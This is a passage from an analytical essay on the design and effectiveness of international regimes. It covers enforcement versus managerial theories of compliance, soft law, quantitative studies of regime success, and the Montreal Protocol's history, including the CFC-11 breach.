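The two scores were almost unrelated in 2010, with a correlation of 0.02. The International Maritime Organization, which regulates shipping, was in the top tenth for pooling because its members decide by majority vote, but its staff of about 300 mostly provide secretarial support. The Andean Community of South American states had the opposite pattern. Its secretariat drafts legislation and can take members to court, but every member has kept its veto over final decisions.

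Organizations with more members tended to delegate and pool more authority. Those covering many policies delegated more but pooled less, probably because governments fear losing a vote on something that matters to their own electorate. In 1965, President de Gaulle brought the European Community to a standstill because he feared that majority voting would endanger farm policies that benefited France. Organizations with one dominant member delegated less. These patterns come from a single year and from formal rules only, so they are better evidence of what states put in writing than of why they did so or who really decides.

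### Six powers

The powers that states grant differ in how far they intrude.

| Power | Body | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Judge the state of climate research | Cannot require any policy |
| Set standards | International Maritime Organization | Adopt technical rules for ships | States can object to many of them in time and stay unbound |
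| Demand information | International Narcotics Control Board | Require yearly figures on legal drugs, and make its own estimate of a country's needs if the government sends none | Depends largely on governments' own figures |
| Inspect | International Atomic Energy Agency | Visit nuclear sites | Its access depends on agreements with each state |
| Judge | European Court of Human Rights | Issue binding judgments against governments | Governments have to carry them out |
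| Sanction | United Nations Security Council | Order all UN members to impose sanctions | Any of five states can veto |

A body may have one of the more intrusive powers without the milder ones. The WTO can authorize sanctions but has no factory inspectors. It leaves the sanctions to the country that won the case, which may raise its tariffs against the loser. Such tariffs are a serious threat from the United States but not from a small island state.

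### Do states need the threat of punishment?

Researchers disagree about whether bodies need the power to sanction at all. The lawyers Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, belong to the "managerial" school, which thinks they rarely do. Downs and colleagues set out the school's argument before attacking it:

1. States generally comply with their treaties.
2. They do so although other states rarely punish violations.
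3. Most violations are not deliberate. They happen because a treaty is ambiguous, because a state lacks the means to comply, or because social or economic conditions change.
4. Punishment is costly, works mainly against weak countries and may provoke retaliation.
5. Regimes should therefore clarify the rules, help states that struggle, and make everybody's behaviour visible.

Chayes and Chayes concede that nobody can verify how well states comply overall. They treat the idea that states tend to comply as a reasonable working assumption, which makes their argument's starting point weaker than it sounds.

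Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is high and punishment rare, but think this is because states mostly sign shallow treaties. In their model, two states have tariffs of 100% and value each period's payoff at 95% of the one before. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds if each state expects two periods of punishment for cheating. As the cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty, so the punishment has to last longer. Even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. States unable or unwilling to punish each other will therefore avoid deep treaties and keep the shallow ones.

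They also doubt that most violations are innocent. Between the world wars, naval treaties limited the size of warships, but Japan and Italy both built cruisers about 20% larger than they had announced, which a vague clause can hardly explain. Rich fishing countries could have afforded to monitor their catches but were often the main violators of fishing agreements. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, adds that negotiators may write an ambiguous clause on purpose because they could not agree on a clear one, and that a government partly chooses its own capacity when it decides how much to spend on oversight. If violators are given money in response, other states may also conclude that they can gain by breaking the rules.

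Part of the dispute is about what counts as punishment. Chayes and Chayes argue that a high chance of discovery can deter a state even without sanctions, because it lowers the expected benefit of cheating. A secret missile programme, for instance, is worth less once a rival finds out and builds missiles of its own. Downs would call the rival's missiles a punishment, since he uses the term for anything that makes cheating less attractive, whether or not it is part of the treaty. The two sides could agree about this case and still disagree about whether a treaty should specify penalties in advance.

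Discovery and punishment also depend on each other. If cheating saves a state *G*, other states discover it with probability *p*, and the penalty is *F*, a state that cares only about money will comply if

*p* × *F* > *G*

Suppose cheating saves $20 million. To deter it, the penalty must exceed $80 million if the chance of discovery is 25%, but only $25 million if the chance is 80%. Better monitoring therefore allows a smaller penalty to be sufficient. But if nobody would react to a violation, the penalty *F* is zero, and even certain discovery would not deter cheating.

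Poor information makes punishment risky as well as less effective. If a monitoring system wrongly reports a violation in 5% of years, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years is about 40%. States that retaliate immediately could destroy an agreement that nobody had broken. Downs therefore recommends that states require more evidence before punishing when information is poor, although leaders who wait may be accused of ignoring violations. Managerial methods are useful here even if Downs is right about punishment, because asking a state to explain itself is an easy way to find out whether it cheated.

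### What evidence would settle the dispute?

A high compliance rate fits both views. The rarity of punishment does too, because a threat that works seldom has to be carried out.

A better test would compare equally deep treaties with and without enforcement. If the managerial school is right, the treaties without enforcement should do about as well. Researchers could also examine what happens after a violation. If states broke a rule because it was genuinely unclear, they should be eager to clarify it, and if they lacked the means to comply, aid should end the violations.

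The history of trade agreements supports the enforcement view. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's predecessor, a country could block a ruling against itself, and members authorized retaliation only once. When states agreed to liberalize trade much further in the 1990s, they also made authorization automatic unless every member opposed it.

Environmental agreements show a similar pattern. Downs reports that of 50 signed by the United States, 35 had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration, five were too vague to classify, and ten specified sanctions, fines or enforcement under national law. Deeper agreements had stronger enforcement, with a correlation of 0.74. But the study measured depth by how much behaviour had changed since each agreement was created, including changes that would have happened anyway. The correlation is also better evidence that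 governments think deep agreements need enforcement than that enforcement works.

The managerial school and Downs and colleagues both cite the rules on oil tankers as evidence for their views. From 1954 to 1978, an international agreement limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but tankers often discharged several times the limit. States then required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water, so that it would not mix with oil. Nearly all owners complied, although the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space. The managerial school stresses that a missing tank is much easier to detect than a discharge at night. Downs and colleagues stress that ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day. Since detection and punishment improved together, we can't tell from this case which mattered more. Ports that could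 check certificates but not detain ships would have provided a better test.

Enforcement seems to matter more for malign problems, while management seems to matter more for benign ones and for states that want to comply but can't. Breitmeier and colleagues report that neither enforcement theory nor management theory alone explains compliance patterns in the International Regimes Database.

### The price of authority

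Giving an international body strong powers can discourage states from joining it. The International Criminal Court can prosecute individuals, including heads of government, but the United States, China, Russia and India are not members. States can also disable a power they granted earlier. In December 2019 the WTO's appeals body lost the ability to hear new cases because the United States had blocked the appointment of judges. A country that lost a case could then stop the ruling from taking effect by filing an appeal, because the appeal could not be heard.

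Some researchers argue that enforcement generally keeps states out of agreements and so slows the growth of cooperation. Downs disputes this, and thinks data from 21 environmental agreements suggest that enforcement slows this growth less than its critics claim. Downs and colleagues propose admitting only states that are unlikely to break the rules, and letting them set stricter ones. But they say they don't know whether states have to choose between strict rules and broad membership.

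States may also accept strong powers only if the rules require less of them. Young finds that binding agreements do not reliably produce more compliance, and that states often weaken an agreement's content to make it binding. Suppose states would adopt a 40% cut in pollution as a goal but accept only a 10% cut as a legal duty. If they achieved half of the goal, they would cut pollution by 20%, twice as much as if they fully met the legal duty.

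Governments sometimes want penalties to be weak. According to Downs, this may explain the penalties in the old trade agreement. Leaders expected to benefit from free trade in most years but knew they might badly want to protect an industry in a recession, and they couldn't specify in advance when that would be. Moderate penalties discouraged frequent cheating but let each government break the rules when the political gain was large enough. This works tolerably for tariffs, which a government can lower again later, but it would be a poor design for a rule where one violation could cause a catastrophe.

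### When soft law hardens and when it replaces binding rules

Hard law is binding and precise, and gives a third party authority to interpret and apply it. Soft law is weaker in at least one of these respects. Abbott and Snidal (2000) argue in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* that governments, firms and campaigners often prefer soft law. It can let willing states proceed when others would block a binding rule. In 1989, eleven of the twelve members of the European Community adopted a charter of workers' rights as a non-binding declaration because Britain would have vetoed a binding one.

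Soft law can prepare the way for hard law. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 was not a binding treaty, but in 1966 states adopted a covenant that turned many of its civil and political rights into legal obligations. Before the Chernobyl accident, the International Atomic Energy Agency had issued voluntary guidelines on reporting radioactive releases and on emergency help. Negotiators used these guidelines as a basis for the two binding agreements that followed the accident.

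A soft rule may also change what states expect of each other, and courts may eventually treat a widespread practice as binding custom. Abbott and colleagues add that accepting a soft commitment can make it harder for a government to object to later rules on the same subject. A government may therefore resist even a declaration.

But negotiations can also end with soft law. The 1992 forest principles were explicitly non-binding, and no binding forest convention followed. In climate policy, states moved from the Kyoto Protocol's binding targets for industrialized countries to national pledges under the Paris Agreement, as Mitchell and colleagues describe. States also increasingly cooperate through informal organizations, and *Informal organizations over time* (2024) notes that these appeal to states partly because they limit how much authority states can delegate.

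Whether a soft rule will become binding is hard to predict. It seems more likely to if it comes with a procedure for adding obligations, if somebody keeps pressing for them, and if an accident or a cheaper remedy changes the minds of reluctant states. Unless those states change their minds, governments can point to the soft rule as proof that they have acted. Even when a binding treaty follows, the soft rule may have contributed little, because whatever made states willing to accept the treaty might have done so without the soft rule.

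### When expertise is enough

Some bodies have no legal power but have influence because others trust their knowledge. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a group of engineers, publishes voluntary technical standards. Companies follow many of them because their products have to work with everyone else's.

Nobody here has a reason to cheat, which is one of the conditions under which Young thinks the lack of enforcement matters little. Expert authority can also be enough when governments disagree about the facts but would want the same thing if they agreed on them.

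Understanding a problem is not enough when states still gain by making it worse. In the earlier model of ten states, no state would act even if an expert panel confirmed all the costs and benefits. Scientific advice did not stop the Whaling Commission from setting unsustainable quotas for years.

Experts also need access to the facts. Scientists can measure carbon dioxide in the atmosphere without any government's permission, so a climate panel can do much of its work without a right to inspect. But when the owner of a closed weapons laboratory controls all the information about it, outside experts can assess only what the owner chooses to show them, unless they have a legal right to see more.

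## What the statistical studies found

Malignancy, uncertainty, capacity and authority all seem likely to matter, but studying one regime can't show how much each does. Two research projects therefore scored many regimes on common scales and looked for patterns. Their results support much of the explanation, but are based on far less data than their apparent precision implies. A later, larger review of treaty evaluations was more pessimistic.

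### Two sets of scored regimes

The Oslo-Seattle project studied 14 regimes. Twelve are environmental, and the other two govern satellite communication and nuclear non-proliferation. Fourteen regimes are too few for statistical analysis, so the researchers divided them into components and into phases before and after major changes. According to Breitmeier and colleagues, this gave 44 cases, of which 37 were usable for studying effectiveness.

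The researchers wrote a case study of each regime and then scored the regime on the scales in the *Oslo/Seattle Project Codebook* (1996). The uncertainty scale runs from 1 (people understand the basic causes and have solid data) to 3 (they have neither). The scale for behavioural change runs from 0 (behaviour got worse) to 4 (a major improvement), compared with what would have happened without the regime. The researchers also judged how close the regime came to the best solution, given what people knew at the time. They could use expert knowledge or their "own best judgement" to decide how much of a change in the problem the regime had caused.

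The International Regimes Database covers 23 regimes, divided into 92 elements, and has more than 200 variables. Two experts, usually a political scientist and a lawyer, scored most elements independently, which produced 172 codings. Two experts' scores for the same element are two opinions about one case, so there are fewer than 172 separate cases. Some published correlations use as many as 135 observations, so they must count some elements twice. If the two experts always agreed, counting every coding separately would make the margin of error about a quarter too small.

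The database's coders recorded whether a problem had improved and then judged how much the regime had contributed, but they did not compare the result with the collective optimum. A regime that brought a large improvement but left most of the problem unsolved can therefore score well in the database and poorly in the Oslo-Seattle data. The problems in the database were also less malign on average, at 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 in the Oslo-Seattle data.

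At least five regimes appear in both projects: ozone, European air pollution, whaling, endangered species and oil pollution from ships. Because of this overlap, agreement between the projects is weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate samples would be.

### How often regimes made a difference

By these scores, regimes often matter. Young reports that regimes changed behaviour in half of the 37 Oslo-Seattle cases and played a significant role in solving the problem in 35%. In the other database, the regime had a significant or very strong influence in 52% of the cases where a problem improved.

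The database also supports the warning against treating compliance as effectiveness. States met or exceeded a regime's requirements in 80 instances, but the regime had a large effect on their behaviour in only 52 of them.

In their 2002 book, Miles and his colleagues rated the ozone regime and the regime against dumping in the North Sea among the effective ones. They found mixed results for European air pollution and satellite communication, and rated the regimes for whaling, endangered species and oil pollution from ships as ineffective. The rating for oil may seem harsh, since nearly all tanker owners eventually installed the separate ballast tanks that the rules required. A single rating for a whole regime can hide such a change, which is a good reason to rate its phases separately.

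Breitmeier and colleagues believe these findings should be enough to reject the more extreme claims of Strange and Mearsheimer. The findings count against the view that regimes never matter. But a realist could reply that every percentage depends on what coders think would have happened without the regime, and that people who study regimes for a living may give them too much credit.

### The odds of success

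One Oslo-Seattle result compares the best and worst circumstances for a regime. When a high-capacity regime dealt with a non-malign problem that people understood fairly well, the chance of a significant or major improvement in behaviour was 95%. The chance fell to 11% when a low-capacity regime dealt with a malign and highly uncertain problem.

The gap is enormous, but the comparison changes malignancy, uncertainty and capacity all at once, so it can't show how much each contributes.

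The 95% figure is also much less certain than it looks. A simple count would need at least 20 cases to give odds of 19 to 1, but Breitmeier and colleagues found only 12 usable non-malign cases when they reanalysed the data, so the figure is probably a statistical model's estimate. Even if all 12 cases had succeeded, the true success rate could easily be lower, because a rate of 78%, or odds of about 3.5 to 1, would still produce twelve successes in a row about one time in twenty.

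Regimes probably do much better in the favourable circumstances than in the unfavourable ones. The exact odds deserve little weight, especially in forecasting how a new regime will do.

### Malignancy and uncertainty together

Breitmeier and colleagues calculated partial correlations to separate the factors. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that two things do not rise or fall together. A partial correlation also removes the influence of another factor. Its square is the share of the remaining variation that the two things have in common, so a partial correlation of 0.40 accounts for only 16%.

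| | Oslo-Seattle: behavioural change | Oslo-Seattle: problem solving | Regimes Database: compliance | Regimes Database: problem change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | −0.36 | −0.31 | −0.30 | −0.20 |
| Malignancy | −0.11 | −0.12 | −0.27 | −0.31 |
| Power advantage for pushers | 0.40 | 0.21 | −0.17 | −0.15 |
| Majority voting | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Institutional capacity | 0.20 | 0.32 | not tested | not tested |
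| Closer collaboration | 0.46 | 0.39 | not tested | not tested |
| Regime improved knowledge | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Deep or dense rules | not tested | not tested | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Legally binding rules | not tested | not tested | 0.05 | −0.27 |

The Oslo-Seattle researchers expected malignancy to matter a great deal, but by itself it had only a weak effect. One possible reason is that most of the problems they studied were malign, which left few benign ones for comparison. Malignancy had a clearer effect in the other database, which has a more even mix.

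In the Oslo-Seattle data, Underdal found that malignancy was far more damaging when uncertainty was also high, a "lethal" combination for problem solving. Good knowledge reduced the effect of malignancy. The International Regimes Database shows a similar but weaker pattern for problem change and no such pattern for compliance.

The threshold experiments suggest why knowledge might have this effect. Once the students knew exactly where the threshold lay, they no longer gained by free riding. Laggards also have more reason to use uncertainty as an excuse when the problem is malign.

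Breitmeier and colleagues also tested the combination of malignancy and uncertainty with logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of success while the others stay the same. In the International Regimes Database, each step up an index combining the two lowered the odds of a substantial contribution to problem change by 58 to 78 percent, depending on the model. The Oslo-Seattle estimates pointed in the same direction but were too imprecise to rule out no effect. The index also can't fully distinguish an extra effect of malignancy and uncertainty occurring together from the sum of their separate effects. An interaction is plausible, but the statistical evidence for it is modest.

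Uncertainty has the more consistent effect across the two projects. In the International Regimes Database, one step up the uncertainty scale multiplied the odds of high compliance by 0.14 or less. A 50% chance would therefore fall to about 12% or less.

Some of the link between knowledge and success may be reverse causation. Successful regimes often pay for monitoring and research, so they may create the knowledge that later seems to explain their success.

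### Powerful pushers and majority votes

The two projects' findings differ most visibly on pushers. A power advantage for pushers was associated with better results in the Oslo-Seattle data but with slightly worse results in the other database.

Breitmeier and colleagues think the difference depends on malignancy, meaning how opposed states' interests are. In the International Regimes Database, the correlation between pusher power and compliance was 0.53 where interests were most opposed and −0.14 where they mostly agreed. This makes sense, because a state that already wants to cooperate doesn't need another to push it.

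But the pattern reverses if researchers measure malignancy by how much states gain from breaking the rules instead of by how far their interests conflict. Both measures are reasonable, so this explanation is weaker than it first appears. The notes to the International Regimes Database also show that Breitmeier scored the distribution of power specifically for the 2011 article, long after the outcomes were known. Pusher power probably helps with some malign problems, but researchers can't determine how much from these data.

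The effect of majority voting is even harder to estimate. Most of the regression estimates are positive, but only one comes close to statistical significance. Only four or five of the Oslo-Seattle cases used majority voting, so one unusual regime could change the result.

### Deep rules and binding rules

The International Regimes Database gives stronger results for the content of rules. Regimes with deep or dense rules had higher compliance and contributed more to solving the problem in every model that included these features. Each step from shallow towards deep rules at least doubled the odds that a regime contributed substantially to changing the problem. Avoiding very shallow rules seemed to matter more than having the deepest ones.

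This finding doesn't necessarily contradict Downs and colleagues, who expect compliance with deep rules to suffer without enforcement, because the database measures compliance in an unusual way. Breitmeier and colleagues multiplied how far states followed the rules by how much the regime had caused them to do so. If a shallow rule requires only what states would have done anyway, the regime scores low even when every state obeys. Deep rules therefore have an advantage on this measure almost by definition.

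A regime may also have deep rules because it was already working, since governments that find their first rules manageable are more willing to adopt stricter ones. Breitmeier and colleagues note that regimes also differ in depth from the outset, which weakens this objection but doesn't remove it.

Compliance was little or no higher under legally binding rules. Binding rules were also associated with smaller contributions to problem change, with the odds of a substantial contribution about 0.3 times as high as under non-binding rules. Young thinks states often weaken rules to make them binding. If so, binding rules should usually require less of states, but the data support this only weakly. These results don't show that making a rule binding does harm, because states may insist on binding rules mainly for problems where they already distrust each other, and those regimes would struggle anyway.

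Higher compliance was also associated with smaller contributions to changing the problem. One would expect this if the easiest rules to obey often achieve the least.

### Combinations that led to success

Regression estimates the average effect of one factor, but a factor may help only in combination with others. Breitmeier and colleagues therefore also used qualitative comparative analysis, a method developed by the sociologist Charles Ragin. Researchers using it code each case as a list of yes-or-no answers and look for combinations that reliably accompany success.

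Suppose one regime succeeds with good knowledge, majority voting and powerful pushers, and another succeeds with good knowledge, majority voting and powerful laggards. Success didn't depend on which side was powerful, so the method drops power and keeps "good knowledge and majority voting" as one pathway to success. It repeats the comparison until it can't simplify the list any further, which can leave several pathways.

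The main pathways were these:

| | Oslo-Seattle: behavioural change | Regimes Database: high compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Malign problems | Good knowledge, with either powerful pushers or high institutional capacity | None found |
| Non-malign problems | Good knowledge, with majority voting, high institutional capacity or no power advantage for pushers | Good knowledge and no power advantage for pushers, with either majority voting or deep rules |

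Every pathway in the table includes good knowledge. Across all the Oslo-Seattle models, only one route to high effectiveness lacked it, and that route combined powerful pushers with high institutional capacity. Solving a malign problem, rather than only changing behaviour, required all three conditions.

Knowledge was less important for explaining failure. In the Oslo-Seattle data, poor knowledge appeared in six of the nine pathways to low effectiveness, and the other database contained many pathways to failure that did not involve high uncertainty. States can understand a problem well and still adopt rules that require little of them, or let one reluctant government block a decision. Good knowledge therefore seems close to necessary for success but far from sufficient.

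The pathways depend on very few cases. For the 12 non-malign problems in the Oslo-Seattle data, Breitmeier and colleagues had to lower the minimum number of supporting observations to one. The International Regimes Database had only 10 or 11 usable observations of malign problems, so the lack of a pathway there doesn't prove that none exists. The method also classifies every case as "high" or "low", and moving one cutoff can create or remove a pathway. Breitmeier and colleagues treat the results as leads for further research, and the evidence doesn't support much more than that.

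### The declines that the models missed

A good explanation should also predict when a regime will get better or worse. The model that Breitmeier and colleagues tested predicted improvements fairly well but missed every decline. It was based on the assumption that a regime's effectiveness would rise or fall whenever its total score on the model's factors did.

The model identified 72% of the increases in behavioural change in the Oslo-Seattle data, and about 80% of the increases in both compliance and problem change in the other database. But only 41% of the compliance increases and 50% of the problem-change increases it predicted in that second database happened.

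In three of the four tests, no regime declined, so the missed declines all come from the fourth, which used the International Regimes Database's measure of problem change.

The model's failure to predict declines in effectiveness is a serious gap, because a regime against a dangerous risk has to keep working after its first success. Effectiveness may fall for reasons that the model doesn't include, such as economic growth or a new technology that the rules don't cover. The data contain too few declines for researchers to know yet whether this is why.

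### The bleaker verdict on treaties

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) pooled statistical evaluations by other researchers instead of relying on experts to score regimes. Hoffman writes for Democracy Without Borders that the team searched 24,096 records and found 224 such studies. His co-author Mathieu Poirier told Nautilus that only about 82 gave enough detail to combine statistically. These covered 53 treaties.

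Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. The review found no measurable overall benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful results, including an increase in child labour. Treaties negotiated by more countries tended to have smaller effects.

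Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design feature that seemed to help, while complaint procedures, oversight and transparency did not. This appears to support Downs over the managerial school, which expects transparency to help a great deal.

The estimate for enforcement, however, comes from only two environmental treaties. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, 9 of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement mechanisms, as did 2 of the 5 environmental treaties and none of the other 28. The team excluded trade and finance treaties when it tested design features. Anything else the two environmental treaties have in common could explain their better results.

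The team's protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, shows that it planned in advance to compare policy areas and enforcement mechanisms. This makes it less likely that the researchers tried many comparisons and reported whichever looked interesting. Even so, two treaties are far too few to support Poirier and Hoffman's conclusion that future treaties outside trade and finance that lack enforcement mechanisms are "unlikely to be worth their considerable effort".

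### Why the two kinds of study disagree

The findings differ partly because the studies cover different subjects. The Oslo-Seattle project and the International Regimes Database deal almost entirely with the environment, while only five of the 53 treaties in the review do. The review's overall conclusion depends heavily on human rights and other areas that the two databases leave out.

The standards of proof differ too. An expert can credit a regime after tracing how it influenced a few governments, while a statistical evaluation usually requires a difference between members and non-members, or between the years before and after a state joined. Young observes that political scientists who write case studies tend to find that regimes matter, whereas economists who use quantitative methods tend to doubt it.

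Comparing member states with non-members can hide a treaty's success. Suppose a treaty leads companies to develop a cleaner product, and pollution then falls by 40% in member states and in the non-members that buy the product. The comparison would show no effect, although the treaty caused the whole reduction.

The estimates also depend on the date from which researchers measure. Hoffman reports that estimated effects were largest when measured from the signing of a treaty, much smaller from ratification and absent from its entry into force. If a state cuts its emissions from 100 to 80 between signing and ratifying, then holds them there, a study that compares the years before and after ratification could miss most of the change. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing a treaty may itself influence governments, but some governments may sign when they have already decided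 to act.

The review also converts every result into a Z-statistic, normally an estimate divided by its standard error. This shows how clearly an effect differs from zero but not how large it is. A treaty that reduces a harm by 1%, with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, has a Z of 5, while one that reduces it by 20%, with a standard error of 15 points, has a Z of only about 1.3. Trade researchers have yearly figures for thousands of pairs of countries, while researchers studying torture or weapons stocks may have only a few poor measurements. Some of the apparent advantage of trade treaties could therefore come from better data.

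For the same reason, the lack of a measurable effect does not prove that a treaty failed. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many treaties have either not worked or not been studied rigorously enough, but the title of the 2022 article mentions only failure.

There is still a good theoretical reason to expect trade treaties to work better. *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* distinguishes between punishments that hit only the offender and punishments that hit everyone. A country can raise tariffs against one trading partner that breaks its promises, but if it responds to another country's emissions by emitting more itself, it also harms all the countries that kept their promises. Threats to harm everyone are less believable, so they can support only treaties that demand little or have few members. The paper argues that this is why climate treaties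 have failed to reduce their members' emissions.

The review tempers the optimistic findings from the expert databases by showing that reliable evidence of success is scarce outside trade and finance. It doesn't overturn those findings, because a shortage of reliable evidence doesn't mean that regimes in other areas rarely succeed.

### Small samples, expert opinions and willing members

The expert databases are too small to support the more complicated models. A common rule of thumb is that logistic regression needs at least ten cases of the rarer outcome for each factor. A model with four factors would therefore need 40 such cases, but the Oslo-Seattle data has only 37 cases in total. Breitmeier and colleagues also ran 19 regressions. Even if none of the factors had any effect, one estimate in twenty would pass the usual 5% test by chance. Results that recur across both datasets, such as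 the effect of uncertainty, are therefore more believable than those that appear in only one or two models.

Mitchell points out that different experts usually scored different regimes. One expert may call an improvement "significant" that another would call "major", so differences in scores between regimes may partly reflect differences between experts. The International Regimes Database used a second expert, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

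States also do not join treaties at random. Suppose ten states that would have cut pollution by 30% anyway join a treaty, while ten that would have cut it by 5% stay out. Even if the treaty changes nothing, its members' cuts will be 25 percentage points larger than the outsiders'. Researchers can adjust for wealth, past pollution and other known differences, but they can rarely measure how much a government wanted to act.

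The bias can also make a treaty look harmful. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic rewards and face few consequences when they break them. If such governments were already becoming more repressive, the treaty would seem to have made things worse. This may explain part of the apparent harm from the children's convention.

The main limitation is that the evidence about malignancy, uncertainty and capacity comes mostly from environmental regimes. Nuclear non-proliferation is the only weapons regime in either database, and neither includes a regime for infectious disease. Breitmeier and colleagues think that models of collective action work fairly well for the environment and trade but seem much less useful for human rights. For weapons and pandemics, close comparison of individual regimes is still a better guide than statistical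 results drawn mostly from fisheries and pollution regimes.

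## Ozone and climate compared

States built the ozone and climate regimes to the same plan, with a framework convention, later agreements that added obligations, and expert panels. Young finds that the ozone regime has gone "from strength to strength" while the climate regime has stalled. Since the regimes look alike, their different results must come from the details of the agreements or from the problems themselves.

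### What nobody knew in 1987

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators, spray cans and foams, could destroy it. CFCs are so stable that they drift upwards intact until ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. The chlorine then reacts in a cycle:

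Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged, so a single atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules.

Ozone loss was a prediction from laboratory chemistry, and nobody had measured it. Estimates of the eventual loss kept changing. The US National Academy of Sciences put it at about 16% in 1979, 5 to 9% in 1982 and 2 to 4% in 1984. The case for a treaty seemed to weaken while governments were negotiating one.

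Two months after states adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. No model had predicted this "ozone hole". Some scientists blamed chlorine, while others suspected winds or the solar cycle. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, research aircraft were still flying into the hole to find the cause. The first results, which pointed strongly to chlorine, came out two weeks later. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the negotiators never discussed the hole, though it is hard to believe it had no influence on them. A scientific panel did not report a loss over the populated northern latitudes until March 1988, when it put the loss at 1.7 to 3% since 1969.

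Governments signed the 1987 Montreal Protocol without solid evidence of the damage, but they had a credible explanation of how CFCs could destroy ozone and, from 1986, an international assessment that gave them a common account of the chemistry. Haas credits an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists with much of the result. Waiting was also risky, because CFC-12, one of the main CFCs, stays in the air for about a century. Its concentration would have kept rising unless emissions fell by roughly 85%, and the protocol required only a 50% cut. The danger would have grown even with perfect compliance, so the protocol's value depended on whether states would tighten it.

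### How the Montreal Protocol works

The protocol limits each country's production and its consumption, which it defines as

consumption = production + imports − exports

A government can work out its country's CFC consumption from the records of a few factories and its customs office, without checking millions of refrigerators. In the 1980s one American company, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. The Montreal Protocol limits the total for each group of chemicals, weighted by how much ozone each chemical destroys, so countries can start with the uses that are cheapest to replace.

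The Montreal Protocol took effect once eleven parties accounting for at least two-thirds of world consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals had ratified it, which ensured that it covered most of the problem from the start. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals got ten extra years to meet the limits.

Trade measures made it costly to stay outside the protocol. Members stopped buying the controlled chemicals from non-members and later stopped selling to them. They also banned imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-member could escape these restrictions by showing that it met the protocol's limits.

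In 1990, China and India had not yet joined the Montreal Protocol and wanted help with the costs before they did. Industrialized countries then agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if those two countries joined. Both did within about two years. The fund pays the extra cost of switching to other chemicals and has approved more than $4 billion in total. Its executive committee has seven industrialized and seven developing countries. If it has to vote, a decision needs a majority in each group, so neither donors nor recipients can run the fund alone.

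The Montreal Protocol's technology panel includes engineers from companies that use the chemicals. They advise governments on which uses of the chemicals have substitutes and what those substitutes cost, which makes it harder for those slow to act to claim that no alternative exists. An engineer may favour an employer's product, but competitors on the panel have a strong reason to object.

The Montreal Protocol's most unusual mechanism is the "adjustment", which lets parties bring forward the deadline for a chemical the treaty already covers. An adjustment binds every party without ratification, whereas tighter treaty limits normally bind only the states that ratify them. It requires a two-thirds vote, with majorities among both developing and industrialized countries, though in practice the parties have decided by consensus. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment that each state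 ratifies.

| Meeting | Limit on the main CFCs in industrialized countries |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Half the 1986 level from mid-1998 |
| London, 1990 | None from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | None from 1996, apart from small essential uses |

The Montreal Protocol required developing countries to phase out chlorofluorocarbons by 2010. In 2016 its parties also agreed at Kigali to reduce hydrofluorocarbons, substitutes that do not deplete the ozone layer but warm the climate.

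### Recovery and the CFC-11 breach

Every UN member state has joined the Montreal Protocol, and together they have phased out nearly 99% of the ozone-depleting substances it bans. According to the 2022 scientific assessment, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, if states keep to the rules. Ozone is recovering slowly because old CFCs are still in the atmosphere.

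Not all states kept to the rules. In 2018 scientists led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that the concentration of CFC-11 was falling much more slowly than expected. Emissions had risen by about 25% after 2012, although governments had reported almost no production since 2010. Eighteen Chinese foam companies then told the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that they used CFC-11. In 2019 scientists used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase, or somewhat more, to eastern China. Chinese authorities raided factories, and global emissions soon fell.

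The protocol's reporting had not revealed the breach, because it relies on governments' figures and has no international inspectors. Independent scientists detected it because CFC-11 mixes through the whole atmosphere and has no natural source. Detection still took about five years. In the repeated game between two polluters, a five-year delay raises the minimum weight that states must place on next year's payoff, relative to this year's, to sustain cooperation from 0.5 to about 0.87. The response worked without formal sanctions, which fits the managerial school's view of compliance, though China also had a reputation and future payments from the fund to protect.

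### Why did the ozone regime succeed?

Some economists doubt that the Montreal Protocol deserves much credit. Young mentions evidence that countries reduced their CFC emissions voluntarily. The United States, for instance, banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, long before any treaty required it. But giving up CFCs in spray cans was relatively easy, and world production rose again in the 1980s as other uses grew. Voluntary action plausibly explains the early cuts in rich countries, but it is a poor explanation for the complete phase-out in China and India, which had asked to be paid for it.

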